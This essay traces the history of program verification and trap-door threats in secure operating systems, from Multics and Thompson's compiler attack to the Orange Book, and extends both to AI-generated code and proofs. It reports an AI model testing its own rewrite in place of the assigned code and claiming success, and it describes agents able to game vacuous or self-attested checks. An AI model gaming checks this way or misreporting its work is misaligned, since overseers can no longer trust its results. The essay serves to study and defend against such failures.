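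Schell and his colleagues knew that an enemy agent might join a development team and build in a trap door. They responded mainly by keeping the kernel small, so that a few vetted people could write it under guard. Proof gave less protection than one might expect. For the highest rating, the Defense Department's 1985 evaluation criteria required a proof that the specification was consistent with a security model, but not a proof that the code met the specification. A programmer could therefore have added a trap door to the code alone without invalidating the required proof.

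The loss of independence that De Millo and his co-authors had predicted also occurred on at least one security project. Clark Weissman of the System Development Corporation, a defence contractor, recalled that the specification and the code were "in a race to finish, and code won". His colleagues then derived the formal specification from the code, which he called a terrible form of reverse engineering. A specification derived this way is no longer an independent check on the coders' work, although the security model still is. Weissman blamed separate teams and tight schedules rather than anyone's bad faith.

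Stephen Walker, in *The advent of trusted computer operating systems* (1980), assessed the ways a verified system might go wrong. The first was that the security policy, the rules that everything below it had to enforce, might not meet the organisation's real requirements. This is the specification-validity objection in a military setting. Walker rated the risk as only moderate and proposed to deal with it by review, because choosing a policy was not "a particularly complex process". He rated the detailed specification and the code as high risks. His ranking makes sense if designers are trying to get things right, since people make more mistakes in long and complicated documents. Someone looking for a loophole might do better to search the short policy, because anything it fails to forbid can pass every later check.

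Other evidence counts against the narrower claim. Walker defined a correct kernel as one that performs its intended function "and no other function", which would exclude a trap door. A proof that the code enforces the policy would rule out any extra function that violates the policy, but not harmful functions that the policy's writers had not considered.

Researchers who studied covert channels went further, since they assumed an opponent who deliberately looks for gaps in the formal model. A Trojan horse, a useful program with a hidden purpose, might have access to top-secret files but be unable to write to an unclassified one. It could still read the unclassified file, and while it did, the system would refuse other programs' attempts to change that file. By reading or not reading, it could signal one bit at a time to an accomplice. But this opponent writes an ordinary program that runs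 on top of the kernel, and the researchers trusted the kernel's own designers.

In 1985, John McLean of the US Naval Research Laboratory looked for a loophole in the specification itself. The dominant security model, by David Bell and Leonard LaPadula, came with a theorem about when a system stays secure. MacKenzie and Pottinger report that McLean described a system, called System Z, that answered any request by downgrading all its users and files to the lowest security level, yet the theorem could still be proved for it. Whether this refutes the model is disputed. McLean was a critic who published the kind of loophole a hostile kernel author might look for, so the narrower claim still holds for how projects treated their own developers.

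## How an adversary changes the objection that the specification may be wrong

In 1979, De Millo and his colleagues gave two forms of the specification-validity objection. One concerns the step from an informal requirement to a formal text, which is unavoidable because people state what they want informally and a program is formal. No proof can cover that step, because a proof needs a formal statement at each end. They thought this was self-evident and were dismayed that anyone disputed it. They had nothing against informal reasoning, so they did not reject verification on these grounds, but they wondered how people who wanted to make programming fully formal could accept an informal step at the start.

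They considered their other form of the objection "by no means so hair-splitting". It holds that proving that a program agrees with its specification has value "only if the specifications and the program are independently derived".

An adversary makes little difference to the informal step, because that step is equally informal whoever writes the program. Independence, however, depends on how the program was produced, so it matters a great deal whether the author was trying to serve the purpose or only to pass the check.

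### Agreement as evidence

Suppose a company wants a program that sorts a list of whole numbers in ascending order. One employee writes the specification and mistakenly requires each number in the output to be strictly smaller than the next. Another, who has heard the request but has not seen the specification, writes a program that correctly turns [2, 1, 2] into [1, 2, 2]. The program therefore fails verification, and when the two employees investigate, they find the mistake in the specification.

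Verification succeeds only if both employees understood the request or both misunderstood it in the same way. Suppose each independently has a 1 in 10 chance of misunderstanding it, and there are 20 equally likely ways to do so. Both are right with probability 0.81, and they make the same mistake with probability 0.1 × 0.1 × 1/20, or 0.0005. A successful proof therefore reduces the chance that the specification is wrong from 1 in 10 to 0.0005/0.8105, or about 1 in 1,600.

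Suppose that a generator has the specification and keeps changing its program until one verifies. If the search is good enough, it succeeds whether or not the specification is right, so the chance that the specification is wrong is still 1 in 10 after verification. Given the slip above, the generator might find a program that drops duplicates, turning [2, 1, 2] into [1, 2]. That program passes if nothing else in the specification forbids it, and nobody has reason to look for the slip. An honest programmer who revises a program to fit its specification still remembers the request and can point out that the specification contradicts it.

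Programmers who work independently sometimes make the same mistakes. Knight and Leveson, in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, had 27 students at two universities write the same program without consulting one another. The program had to decide from radar data whether to launch an interceptor at an approaching object. Each version first had to pass its own set of 200 random tests. Knight and Leveson then ran every version on a million more tests and compared the results with those from a program they had good reason to trust. Six versions never failed, and 23 of the 27 were right more than 99.9% of the time. But versions failed on the same test substantially more often than they would have if their failures were independent, and on some tests eight versions failed together.

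Knight and Leveson had expected different programmers to make the same mistakes, because people tend to find the same things difficult, such as boundary cases. When they asked the students which parts had been hardest, the answers were surprisingly similar. All the students worked from one specification, so the experiment compared programs with each other and not with a specification, but the explanation probably applies to both comparisons. In the sorting example, if one misunderstanding accounts for half of all mistakes, the chance of a wrong specification after a successful proof rises from 1 in 1,600 to about 1 in 300, which is still far better than 1 in 10.

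AI models share mistakes too. *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (2026) compared programs by twelve language models on 224 problems. Programs from different models failed on the same tests far more often than they would have if their failures were independent, although mixing models helped somewhat. *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (2026) points out that programmers with the same training or reference materials tend to misinterpret a requirement in the same way. A single model that writes both the specification and the program brings nearly the same background to both. Using a different notation doesn't help much either. Knight and Leveson mention an earlier experiment with specifications in three languages, all written by the same person, and remark that their "independence was syntactic only".

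Some users of AI provers therefore write the specification themselves. A commenter on the blog post *Interactive theorem proving is not adversarially robust* writes the main theorem statements with as little AI help as possible, so that only the commenter's own "(hopefully random) mistakes" affect them. This stops a generator from planting a flaw in the statement, but the generator can still search for one that the commenter left by accident.

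### The argument for a generator that searches

The slip in the sorting specification made it too strict, so a correct program failed. A specification can also be too weak, in which case a correct program passes and the mistake stays hidden. Suppose the company's specification requires only that, for any two positions i < j in the output, the number at i is no larger than the number at j. It doesn't require the output to contain the same numbers as the input. Every correct sorting program meets this specification, but so does a program that always returns an empty list, like the one GenProg produced.

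Experts have published specifications of sorting that require the output to be in order but not to contain the same elements as the input. *Development of a Methodology for Classifying Software Errors* (Gerhart, 1976) includes a survey by Gerhart and Lawrence Yelowitz of errors in published specifications and programs. They noted that papers on proving programs correct often made this omission, which would let a program "sort" a list by setting every element to 0. A University of Washington teaching slide, *Another classic mis-specification*, shows a similar program that writes the number i at position i.

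An independent author makes this kind of omission harmless without detecting it, because the author knows what sorting is and writes a program that sorts. A generator that works only from the specification does not provide this protection. The objection can then be restated:

1. A proof shows that a program belongs to S, the set of programs that satisfy the specification.
2. S contains programs that fail the purpose.
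3. An honest author, who is trying to serve the purpose, rarely writes one of those programs.
4. A generator that searches for whatever passes may favour them.
5. The same proof therefore supports less confidence that the program serves its purpose when it comes from such a generator.

### Which program the proof covers

The first premise helps only if the proof is about the program that people will run. *Interactive theorem proving is not adversarially robust* describes a case in which an early version of Google's Gemini model was given a deliberately faulty insertion sort and asked for a property-based test, which checks a general property on many inputs. Gemini rewrote the sort correctly, tested its own version and reported success. A proof can likewise be about the wrong program if the generator may choose which program to prove, even if the specification has no gap.

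### Repairing the sorting specification

If every program in S serves the purpose, the argument fails at its second premise. The sorting specification can get quite close to this, though the obvious repairs leave gaps:

| Added requirement | Input | Wrong output that still passes |
|---|---|---|
| The output has the same length as the input | [3, 1, 2] | [0, 0, 0] |
| It also has the same total | [3, 1, 2] | [2, 2, 2] |
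| It has the same length and the same set of values | [1, 1, 2] | [1, 2, 2] |

Gerhart and Yelowitz used the repair based on the total to make a point about permutations, which are rearrangements of a list. Proofs often rely on three facts: a list is a permutation of itself, swapping two elements gives a permutation, and a permutation of a permutation is a permutation. All three remain true if "is a permutation of" means "has the same total as". A proof can legitimately use these facts, but a specification that defined permutation by them alone would be too weak.

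The repair that works requires every value to occur exactly as often in the output as in the input. Because the output must also be in order, each input then has exactly one possible output. *Spotting Specification Gaps with Small Proof-Oriented Tests* (Swamy and Lahiri, 2026) describes checking specifications for this kind of property in a library of textbook algorithms that AI agents had written and verified. For insertion sort, an agent proved from the specification that the input [3, 1, 2] can only produce [1, 2, 3].

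If the company cares only about the list it gets back, the specification now covers everything it wants. A proof's validity doesn't depend on who wrote it, so even a hostile generator cannot return a wrong list if the checker works and the proof's model matches the machine.

But the company probably cares about more than the list. Gerhart and Yelowitz thought a rigorous specification should include limits on time and storage, and observed that articles on program proving usually ignored them. The repaired specification permits a program that tries every ordering until it finds an ascending one. Twenty different numbers have about 2.4 × 10¹⁸ orderings, and trying them all at a billion per second would take about 77 years. If the proof establishes only partial correctness, meaning that the answer is right if the program stops, even a program that runs forever passes. A program could also meet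 the specification while filling the machine's memory with unnecessary copies, or sending the list to a stranger before returning it.

Swamy and Lahiri's specification limits running time with a counter for the program's operations, which may reach at most n(n − 1)/2 for a list of n numbers, or three for [3, 1, 2]. The counter exists only for the proof and is absent when the program runs. The published postcondition restricts only the counter's final value, so a program that did extra work without counting it would apparently pass.

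Other requirements appear when the list contains records instead of bare numbers. A company that sorts employees by department may want people in the same department to stay in their previous order. The University of Washington slide lists this property, called stability, as a further complication. The proof may also make false assumptions about the machine. The newsletter Computer Things describes informal proofs of binary search that treated integers as unlimited. On many real machines, a large enough sum overflows and produces the wrong number.

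Honest programmers may write a slow sort or forget about overflow, but hardly any would write a sort that waits an extra second whenever a certain salary appears in the list. The repaired specification also permits this sort, which would let anyone who times the program learn whether that salary is there.

Sorting is unusually easy to specify, because one short condition determines the whole output. Swamy and Lahiri's small tests uncovered gaps in the specifications of eight other algorithms. The specification for a hash table, which stores items for quick retrieval, allowed insertion to report failure every time, even when there was space. Another algorithm was supposed to find the set of links with the lowest total weight that connects all the points in a network. Its specification covered only the sizes of some arrays and a few boundary values. The agents later repaired both specifications,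 but Swamy and Lahiri warn that the tests may have missed other gaps.

### How honest authors reach the gap

Gerhart once made a similar omission herself, in a specification for magic squares, which are square grids of numbers whose rows, columns and main diagonals all have the same sum. She had become absorbed in the proof, which needed several results from number theory, and forgot to require that an N × N grid contain each number from 1 to N² once. Her program still generated real magic squares.

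According to a story she and Yelowitz heard, a computer science professor set the same incomplete specification as an assignment, and one student handed in a program that filled the grid with zeros. The professor was furious, but the program met the specification. The two programs illustrate the contrast between the third and fourth premises well, though one anecdote cannot show how often either kind of author writes a program that meets the specification but not its intent.

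Honest programmers are more likely to write a wrong program that meets the specification when they overlook the same thing as the specification's author. Suppose the specification defines "the same numbers" as the same set of values, without requiring the same length, and the programmer independently stores the numbers in a structure that ignores repeats. The program turns [3, 1, 2, 1] into [1, 2, 3] and meets the specification, because both people forgot about duplicates, though neither was looking for a loophole. Knight and Leveson's results suggest that such coincidences are most likely in awkward boundary cases, so the third premise is least reliable there.

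### What leads a search to the gap

The student's program was easier to write than Gerhart's and much easier to prove correct, since every row of zeros adds up to zero. If a generator must supply a proof with its program, the difficulty of the proof affects which programs it finds first. Gerhart and Yelowitz described the permutation property as "messy to state and prove". Under the specification that omits it, a program that returns an empty list is almost trivial to prove correct, whereas a real sort still needs a proof that its output is in order. Requiring a proof can therefore push a search towards programs that exploit a gap in the specification.

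A generator may also not need to exploit the gap. Sorting algorithms are standard textbook material, and a model that can already write and prove one may do so at the first attempt. AI agents wrote the code in Swamy and Lahiri's library while several specifications were weak enough to permit useless programs. Swamy and Lahiri describe repairs to specifications and proofs, and do not report that the agents had exploited the gaps. The agents' ordinary attempts to implement textbook algorithms seem to have protected the library much as an honest author's intentions would have.

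A generator that tries random changes may never produce a program that misbehaves in a way the specification permits. Someone who reads the specification can find such a program much more easily. If the precondition covers only lists of fewer than a million numbers, any reader can see that the proof places no restriction on longer ones. An ordinary sorting program would handle longer lists correctly anyway, because its author would have no reason to treat them differently, but a saboteur could deliberately make the program fail on them.

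The fourth premise is therefore true of some generators and tasks but not others. It is most plausible when the search is strong enough to find a wrong program, and either that program is easier to produce or prove than a right one or somebody wants it.

When the premises do hold, the loss of confidence can be large, as in the earlier calculation, where selection raised the chance of a bad program from one in a million to 63%. But a valid proof still shows that the program meets its specification. If the specification requires that the program never read outside its own memory, the proof guarantees this no matter who wrote the program.

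### Specifications that every program satisfies

A specification that excludes nothing is the opposite extreme from an empty gap. Ladkin used such a specification in his reply to Fetzer. He thought Fetzer's argument failed because it left out specifications, and he added that people also need to check that the specification is correct.

A completely trivial specification does not favour bad programs, however. The generator's first attempt passes, so the result is usually good if its first attempts usually are. A search becomes dangerous when the specification rejects many attempts but still accepts some bad ones, or when the generator has another incentive, such as keeping the program short. If the specification is trivial and shorter programs are rewarded, a program that does nothing scores best.

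People sometimes write, by accident, a specification that every program satisfies. *Interactive theorem proving is not adversarially robust* warns that people very commonly misdefine a concept in a way that makes the proof trivial. For example, if no input can meet the precondition, every program satisfies the specification because there are no permitted inputs on which it could fail.

Researchers in model checking developed a test for a related problem. A model checker is a program that checks whether a property holds in a finite model of a system. *Formal Requirement Elicitation and Debugging for Testing and Verification of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2016) gives the example of a property that requires every request to receive an acknowledgement. If a modelling error prevents any request from occurring, the property holds vacuously, which means that it holds but the check has shown nothing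 about acknowledgements.

To detect this, a checker can replace part of the property with something stronger and try again. Here it replaces "an acknowledgement follows" with a statement that is always false, so the new property can hold only if there are no requests. If it does hold, the part about acknowledgements did not affect the original result. Purandare and Somenzi's *Vacuum Cleaning CTL Formulae* credits Beer and colleagues (2001) with an efficient method for a restricted set of properties. Kupferman and Vardi's *Vacuity detection in temporal model checking* (2003) uses a stricter definition that examines whether every part of a property affects its truth in the system. It also shows how to generate an "interesting witness", which here would be a run in which a request occurs and an acknowledgement follows.

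The same idea works on the sorting specification that requires only order. Replacing "the number at i is no larger than the number at j" with a false statement leaves a stronger property, which holds only if the output has fewer than two items. A program that always returns an empty list has this property, so the check flags it. A real sort does not, so it passes without a warning. But so does a program that always returns [1, 2], because its output has two items in order. The check would catch a program that returned an empty list by mistake, but a generator that learned of the check could evade it with a slightly less trivial program.

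*A Framework for Inherent Vacuity* describes how to look for vacuity even before there is a system to check. By a known theorem, a specification holds vacuously in every system that satisfies it if and only if it is equivalent to one of its mutations, such as the stronger property above. The sorting specification is not equivalent to that property, since [1, 2, 3] satisfies the specification but not the property. Vacuity checks find parts of a specification that do not affect whether it holds, but they cannot detect a missing requirement.

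Bhardwaj, Singh and Bhardwaj (2026), in *Bounded Loops*, found that checks for whether an AI agent has finished a task can pass vacuously. In their own published catalogue, 47 checks that had passed review would pass if the thing they were supposed to examine was missing, so an agent could pass them by deleting its work. One was meant to catch invented legal citations, but it searched only for citations to law reports on its reference list, so it never examined an invented case cited to a report that wasn't on the list.

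Bhardwaj and his co-authors distinguish vacuity from "self-attestation", in which the work is present and the criterion is strict, but the agent being checked supplies the value that the check uses. Requiring the work to exist does not prevent this. The check has to take the value from a source the agent cannot control, which restores some of the independence that De Millo and his co-authors wanted. Bhardwaj and his co-authors guarantee only that the agent cannot alter the check. They do not claim that the agent and whoever wrote the check make unrelated mistakes.

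The repaired checks rejected all 209 pieces of deliberately damaged work in the first test. With no further repairs, the same checks passed 23.3% of work damaged in new ways. The repairs had worked much better on the faults in the first collection than on faults in general. The programs that damaged the work could not consult the checks, so 23.3% is a rate for accidental errors. An agent that could try its faults against the checks and keep the ones that passed would probably achieve a higher rate.

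## Malicious developers in computer security evaluation, 1970s and 1980s

Someone who writes part of a system can plant a flaw in it instead of searching for other people's mistakes. In 1972 and 1973 two US Air Force officers, Paul Karger and Roger Schell, tested how much such a person could do by attacking Multics, a time-sharing operating system that Honeywell sold and that the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) had helped to develop. They looked for existing flaws and also planted their own to see whether anyone would notice.

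### The Multics evaluation

The Air Force wanted a single computer in the Pentagon to serve users with every level of clearance, from none to Top Secret. It proposed that Honeywell strengthen Multics for this, but Honeywell replied that the system was already secure enough. *Multics Security Evaluation* (Karger and Schell, 1974) was an attempt to show otherwise. It describes attacks on two installations, one at MIT and one at an Air Force research centre. Karger and Schell found weaknesses in the hardware, the software, and procedures such as audit records. They reprinted the study with a commentary in *Thirty Years Later* (2002). They estimated that the attacks took 257 hours of work and $1,560 of computer time. An attacker needed the skills of a recent computer science graduate with nine months' experience of programming Multics.

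To plant a trap door in Multics, the evaluators first exploited flaws in the supervisor, the system's privileged core, to change the name under which the system checked their permissions. They took on the identity of the staff who maintained the system's library, which let them alter the stored machine code of Multics. They then reset the recorded modification dates, because the staff regularly checked those dates for unauthorised changes.

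The trap door was in a routine that checks the name of a device. Just before finishing, the altered routine looked at the 72 bits that followed its last argument in memory. If they matched a password, it used the supervisor's privileges to copy a word of memory from one address to another, both chosen by the caller. Otherwise it behaved as before. Karger and Schell estimated that this trap door took them 18 hours. A tester who already knew which routine to call, and who tried a billion passwords a second, would need about 150,000 years to try all of the about 4.7 × 10²¹ possible passwords.

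Their choice of routine is a clear case of adversarial error because they based it on the release schedule, which doesn't affect where a careless programmer makes a mistake. They first put a trap door in a routine for deleting directories. Then they noticed that the next release of Multics would include a revised version of that routine, recompiled from its source code. This would have erased the trap door, which existed only in the machine code, so they put it in a routine that the release left unchanged.

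Karger and Schell told Honeywell about this work in the spring of 1973, and Honeywell recompiled the routine before the trap door could reach other sites. For Honeywell's next machine, the two planted a harmless change, one instruction short of a working trap door, in the development system at MIT. Honeywell distributed the change with Multics, and Karger and Schell confirmed that a copy had reached the Pentagon. Their published study hinted at it briefly, but nobody found it until about a year later, when the altered routine returned an unexpected error during General Motors' audit of its own Multics installation.

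*Subversion as a Threat in Information Warfare* (Anderson, Irvine and Schell, 2004) reports that the manufacturer could not find some of these trap doors even with details of how they worked. Karger and Schell's own commentary mentions only the hint, which is weaker evidence that the trap doors were undetectable. It is still enough to show that a company selling an unusually secure system had let unauthorised code through its quality control to customers. Karger and Schell also reject a story that they succeeded only because they had special access. Both had once worked on Multics at MIT, but they left months before anyone proposed the study. They used no privileged accounts at MIT, where any user could read the source code. They did use privileged accounts at the research centre to debug attacks before trying them at MIT, and at the Pentagon to confirm that the altered copy had arrived.

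Honeywell then strengthened Multics for the Pentagon. The preface to the design, reproduced in IEEE TCSP's *Early Computer Security Papers, Part I*, states that the design relies on a "non-malicious" user concept, meaning that no user would make a concerted effort to get round the controls. It adds that the design is not claimed to be impenetrable. The designers wrote down their assumption about honesty, whereas participants in the public debate over verification had left theirs unstated. Karger and Schell recommended the improved system only for places where every user had at least a Secret clearance.

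### Why an attacker would plant a flaw

Philip Myers, a student at the Naval Postgraduate School, examined this kind of attack in general in his 1980 thesis, *Subversion: The Neglected Aspect of Computer Security*. According to the abstract that IEEE TCSP reproduces, he distinguished three ways a computer's internal protections fail. In inadvertent disclosure, an accident or human error exposes information. In penetration, an attacker exploits an existing flaw in the system. In subversion, an attacker inserts hidden functions during the system's development, distribution or maintenance. Myers thought subversion was the most attractive method for a serious attacker.

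A penetrator depends on other people's mistakes and may lose access whenever somebody repairs one, whereas a subverter can put a flaw where repairs are unlikely and give it a trigger that nobody will hit by chance. The person who plants the flaw need not be the person who uses it. Anderson and colleagues point out that years may pass between planting and use, which makes it hard to establish who was responsible.

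A trap door in the operating system gives an attacker more access than a Trojan horse does. A Trojan horse runs with the permissions of whoever started it, so the system's controls still apply to it. A trap door in the code that enforces those controls can bypass them for anyone who knows the trigger.

How often developers subverted systems is uncertain, since a successful subversion leaves little evidence. Schell therefore had to invent a scene to illustrate the danger in *Computer Security* (2013), a reprint of his 1979 article for the Air Force. In the scene, a KGB officer tells Soviet officials that penetrating American computers is the greatest intelligence breakthrough since the breaking of German and Japanese ciphers. By 2002, Karger and Schell could cite indirect evidence from "Easter eggs", jokes that programmers hide in commercial software, usually without their managers' authorisation.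 They appear only when a user enters a particular key. A programmer who can get an animation past quality control could presumably get a trap door past it too.

### A trap door in the compiler

The Pentagon's contract required Honeywell to supply the source code of Multics so that the Air Force could recompile it. Recompiling would remove any trap door that existed only in machine code. A trap door in the source code would remain, although someone reading the source might find it. In 1974 Karger and Schell described an attack through the compiler that neither recompiling nor reading the source would catch.

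Suppose an attacker alters the machine code of a compiler so that it treats two inputs specially:

- When it compiles the operating system, it adds a trap door to the result.
- When it compiles the compiler's own source code, it adds both of these special cases to the result.

The compiler translates everything else correctly. The source code of both the operating system and the compiler is clean. A suspicious user who rebuilds the compiler from its clean source needs a compiler to do so, and if they use the existing one, it puts the special cases back.

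Karger and Schell thought a compiler trap door would cost perhaps five times as much as their other trap doors, and that even several hundred times as much would be a small expense for a foreign intelligence service. They did not build one, but Ken Thompson, co-creator of the Unix operating system, did. He described it in his Turing Award lecture, published in 1984 as *Reflections on Trusting Trust*. His altered compiler recognised the Unix login program and made it accept an extra password he had chosen. Thompson credited the idea to an Air Force document he could not identify and asked for a better citation. Karger and Schell sent him a new copy of their study, and he corrected the reference when the lecture was reprinted.

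Thompson concluded that no amount of verification or scrutiny of source code protects people from untrusted code. A proof about what a program's source code does applies to the running program if the machine code matches the source. The altered compiler makes that assumption false without affecting any step of the proof. Proving the compiler's source code correct doesn't help either, because a corrupt compiler can mistranslate the verified source of its replacement.

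A proof about machine code does not depend on the compiler that produced it. The proofs of open-source libraries that Anthropic announced in October 2026 are of this type. But they still depend on a model of the processor and on a proof checker, which is itself a compiled program. Thompson noted that an attacker could alter an assembler, a loader or a processor's microcode instead of a compiler.

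A proof about source code also doesn't rule out accidental compiler bugs, and a few of these can survive recompilation. But a bug that affects the login program will usually affect many other programs too, so ordinary use tends to reveal it, whereas Thompson's alteration affected only the programs he had chosen.

David A. Wheeler published a reply in 2005, which he called diverse double-compiling. It requires the source code of the suspect compiler, A, and a second compiler, T, that can translate it. The check then has three steps:

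1. Compile A's source code with T. Call the result X.
2. Compile A's source code again, this time with X. Call the result Y.
3. Compare Y with A's existing machine code, bit by bit.

X will differ from A's machine code because T chooses different machine instructions. But if T has translated correctly, X behaves as A's source code specifies. If A is also clean, A and X are two translations of the same source, so they must produce the same output from the same input. A produces its own machine code when it compiles its own source, so Y should match that code exactly. If A contains Thompson's trap door, its machine code includes the special cases, which Y lacks.

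The check assumes that T has no trap door that affects how it compiles A's source, though T may have other faults, even other trap doors. An accidental bug in T would probably cause a mismatch and a false alarm. A false match requires T to insert the same special cases as A, which probably means that somebody corrupted both compilers in a coordinated way. A user therefore gains most by choosing a T that the attacker could not have foreseen or reached. The check also assumes that A always produces the same output from the same source, without adding details such as the date.

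Wheeler applied the method to real compilers, including GCC, a widely used compiler for C and other languages. A match shows only that the machine code corresponds to the source code, so people still have to check the source code for trap doors, by reading it or by proving properties of it.

### Less code to guard

Schell's main defence against trap doors in source code was to keep the kernel small. The Air Force study that he had commissioned in 1972, led by the consultant James Anderson, introduced the reference monitor. This is the combination of hardware and software that checks every attempt by any program to reach any data. Karger and Schell list three conditions for it:

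- nobody can tamper with it;
- the system invokes it for every reference to data;
- it is small enough for people to prove it correct.

The software part is the security kernel. If the kernel works, a trap door elsewhere in the operating system cannot give a program access to data that the kernel would deny it. The part of Multics that ran with full privileges occupied about 628,000 bytes in 1973. MacKenzie and Pottinger describe a demonstration kernel for a smaller machine that had about 20 subroutines and 1,000 instructions.

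When Digital Equipment Corporation (DEC) developed a kernel for its VAX computers in the 1980s, it kept the development machine in a laboratory that only members of the kernel group could enter. Inside the laboratory, the machine stood in a separate locked room that the developers called a cage. A key-card system controlled both doors, and the machine had no connection to DEC's internal network. These measures made it harder for outsiders to tamper with the code, but they could not stop a member of the group from doing so.

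Kernels also grew. The VAX kernel reached almost 50,000 executable statements. The kernel of SCOMP, Honeywell's secure communications processor, had about 10,000 lines of code, and another 10,000 lines outside it also had to be trustworthy. Some ordinary services cannot work under strict security rules. A program that manages printers, for instance, has to read top-secret files and also send unclassified files to other printers. A rule against passing information from a higher level to a lower one would forbid this combination, so designers exempted such programs and relied on them not to mix the two. The kernel and the exempted programs together form the trusted computing base, the parts of a system that must work correctly for its security guarantee to hold. A hostile developer could do damage through any program in it.

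### The Orange Book

The Defense Department published the final version of its Trusted Computer System Evaluation Criteria, called the Orange Book after its cover, in 1985. It sorted systems into classes from D, with minimal protection, up to A1. Multics, with its security enhancements, reached B2 that year. Class A1 required a proof about the system's design and had rules aimed at people who might tamper with the system before it reached its users.

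Karger and Schell trace one of these rules to their compiler trap door. Developers had to generate new versions from source code, using a compiler under strict configuration control, so they recorded and authorised every change to it. They also had to protect the master copies of everything that went into the system, and customers needed a way to confirm that their copy matched the master. These rules make it harder to corrupt a compiler or a delivery, but they do not show that the compiler was clean when the controls began.

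Anderson and colleagues cite a 2003 attack on the source code of the Linux operating system that shows why it is useful to compare copies. Somebody had added two lines to a public copy of the code. They looked like a check for invalid options, but they had one equals sign where two belonged, so they gave the program that triggered them full control of the machine. The developers noticed because the copy no longer matched the master. If they had found the lines in the master, they might have taken the missing equals sign for a typing error.

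Companion guidance from 1985 helped government departments decide which class they needed. It called an environment "closed" if the applications were under adequate configuration control and the people who wrote and maintained them had high enough clearances for departments to presume that they had not introduced malicious code. For data classified Secret or above, that meant at least a Secret clearance. Any other environment was "open", and could require a higher class of system for the same data and users. Departments were thus estimating the honesty of developers, and could accept weaker technical protection where they had better reasons to trust them. A security clearance is imperfect evidence of honesty, however, since spies sometimes hold one.

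### The dispute over proofs of design

Class A1 required a proof that the specification satisfied a security model, usually Bell–LaPadula, but only an informal argument that the code matched the specification.

In 1979 Grace Nibaldi of the Mitre Corporation, a research organisation that worked for the Air Force, had proposed a more ambitious scale. Its fourth level required proof about the specification, the fifth extended the proof to the source code, and the sixth extended the analysis to the machine code that the compiler produced. Analysing the machine code could have exposed a compiler trap door. The Defense Department expected to add a class A2 with proofs about code, but it never did.

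Robert Boyer and J Strother Moore, the creators of a leading theorem prover, attacked the compromise in 1985. MacKenzie and Pottinger quote them as objecting that verifying a program's design is no reason to trust the program until someone shows that the running program implements that design. They especially distrusted projects in which one team wrote the code while an unrelated team wrote the specification and checked it for security. They called this a "travesty of mathematical proof" and accused the Defense Department of "authorizing this nonsense".

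Boyer and Moore's objection is compatible with that of De Millo and his colleagues, who had wanted programs and specifications to have independent origins. Independence is valuable only if somebody then compares the two. In the projects that Boyer and Moore criticised, no proof connected the specification to the code, so the code could have contained anything.

Peter Neumann of SRI International defended proofs of design because he thought they would find the most flaws soonest. He considered it unrealistic to prove a whole system correct from the hardware up, because the manufacturer would release several new versions before anyone finished. He also said that proofs about code were "absolutely irrelevant if the specifications were wrong".

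The figures support Neumann on feasibility. MacKenzie and Pottinger cite an estimate that a highly trained specialist produced two to six verified lines of code a day, and that there were probably fewer than 200 such specialists. At that rate, with 220 working days a year, the 20,000 trusted lines of SCOMP would have taken one specialist about 15 to 45 years, and the VAX kernel roughly 40 to 110.

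Neumann's argument also fits accidental error better than adversarial error. If designers and programmers are both honest, it makes sense to look first where mistakes do the most harm. A hostile programmer would put the trap door in the code, which the proof did not cover. Boyer and Moore were right that, in that case, a proof of the design gives little reason to trust the running system.

### What the A1 systems cost

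Honeywell's SCOMP was the first system to receive an A1 rating, in 1985. The verification tools were slow and could not fully handle a complex specification, so people had to do much of the analysis by hand. Honeywell sold fewer than 30 of the original version and never broke even. When it considered a new version, it settled for B3, the class below A1, and gave up formal proof, because its marketing staff estimated that an A1 rating would enlarge the market by at most 5% compared with B3.

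The System Development Corporation began work in 1984 on Blacker, a set of devices to protect the Defense Data Network. To avoid having to derive the specification from the code again, the company taught its programmers the formal notation and had the specification team review the design documents and the code. The team spent many hours on these reviews and found problems early. It also wrote and proved its specifications about three times on average before it found a workable level of detail. Blacker received its A1 rating in 1991, after five years of evaluation. The reviews at least meant that people who understood the specification read the code and could notice anything that did not belong.

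DEC started planning the VAX kernel in 1981 and had a research prototype by 1984, but customers did not begin full testing until late 1989. The developers believed that the kernel could earn an A1 rating, although they never completed its formal specification. DEC then cancelled the kernel. Steven Lipner, the manager responsible, judged that too few customers would buy it. By then the hardware was ageing and many customers had moved from shared computers to individual workstations. Export controls would also have obstructed sales, even to close allies.

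MacKenzie and Pottinger describe a vicious circle in which evaluation took years and made secure products expensive and out of date, so customers chose cheaper ones and the market shrank further. They add that civilian agencies and companies did not think they faced the same high-level threat as the military. The commercial failures are therefore evidence of what customers would pay for, but provide little evidence about whether the methods kept hostile developers out.

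### Proving that a trap door is absent

By the early 2000s few people were still discussing subversion. Emory Anderson, a US Navy officer studying at the Naval Postgraduate School, set out to show how easy it remained. *A Demonstration of the Subversion Threat* (Anderson 2002) describes changes to Linux that let an attacker bypass the file permissions on a server. The changes total eleven lines of code, spread over several places in the operating system. A malformed network packet, of a type that Linux would normally discard, triggers the bypass. In the demonstration, a user tries to open another person's file and the server refuses. After a packet with the right contents arrives, the same user can read and change the file. Another packet restores the normal checks.

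Anderson admits that his task was in some respects easier than a real subverter's, because he could plant the code openly and made no serious effort to disguise it. The demonstration therefore shows how little code a trap door needs, but not that reviewers would have missed the code.

Anderson, Cynthia Irvine and Schell later argued that defenders have to prove that a system contains no malicious artifice, their term for any hidden function that a subverter plants. They reasoned that an attack requires means, motive and opportunity, and that defenders can only limit opportunity, because too many people have the necessary skills and a determined state will have a motive. Guards and background checks reduce opportunity, but defenders who relied on them alone would have to be certain of everyone who handles the system during its lifetime. Standards for good software development are not enough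 either, because they assume that everyone on a team wants to produce secure software.

Anderson and colleagues illustrate the alternative with an example from the computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra. A sealed box that adds two 72-bit numbers has 2¹⁴⁴ possible inputs, about 2.2 × 10⁴³, which is too many to test. But if the builder makes the box from 72 one-bit adders, each adder takes only two digits and a carry, so it has eight possible inputs. A tester can check all the adders with 576 cases, then check the connections between them. This works only if the tester can open the box and confirm that it contains nothing else. A hostile builder could include 72 perfect adders and an extra circuit that changes the answer for one pair of numbers.

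They would apply the same approach to a security kernel. Developers first prove that a formal model of the security policy is sound. They then trace every part of the implementation back to the policy and show that the system needs that part to enforce the policy or protect itself. Code that they cannot trace does not belong in the kernel. This tracing should therefore expose a trap door that consists of extra code, even if nobody knows what triggers it or what it does.

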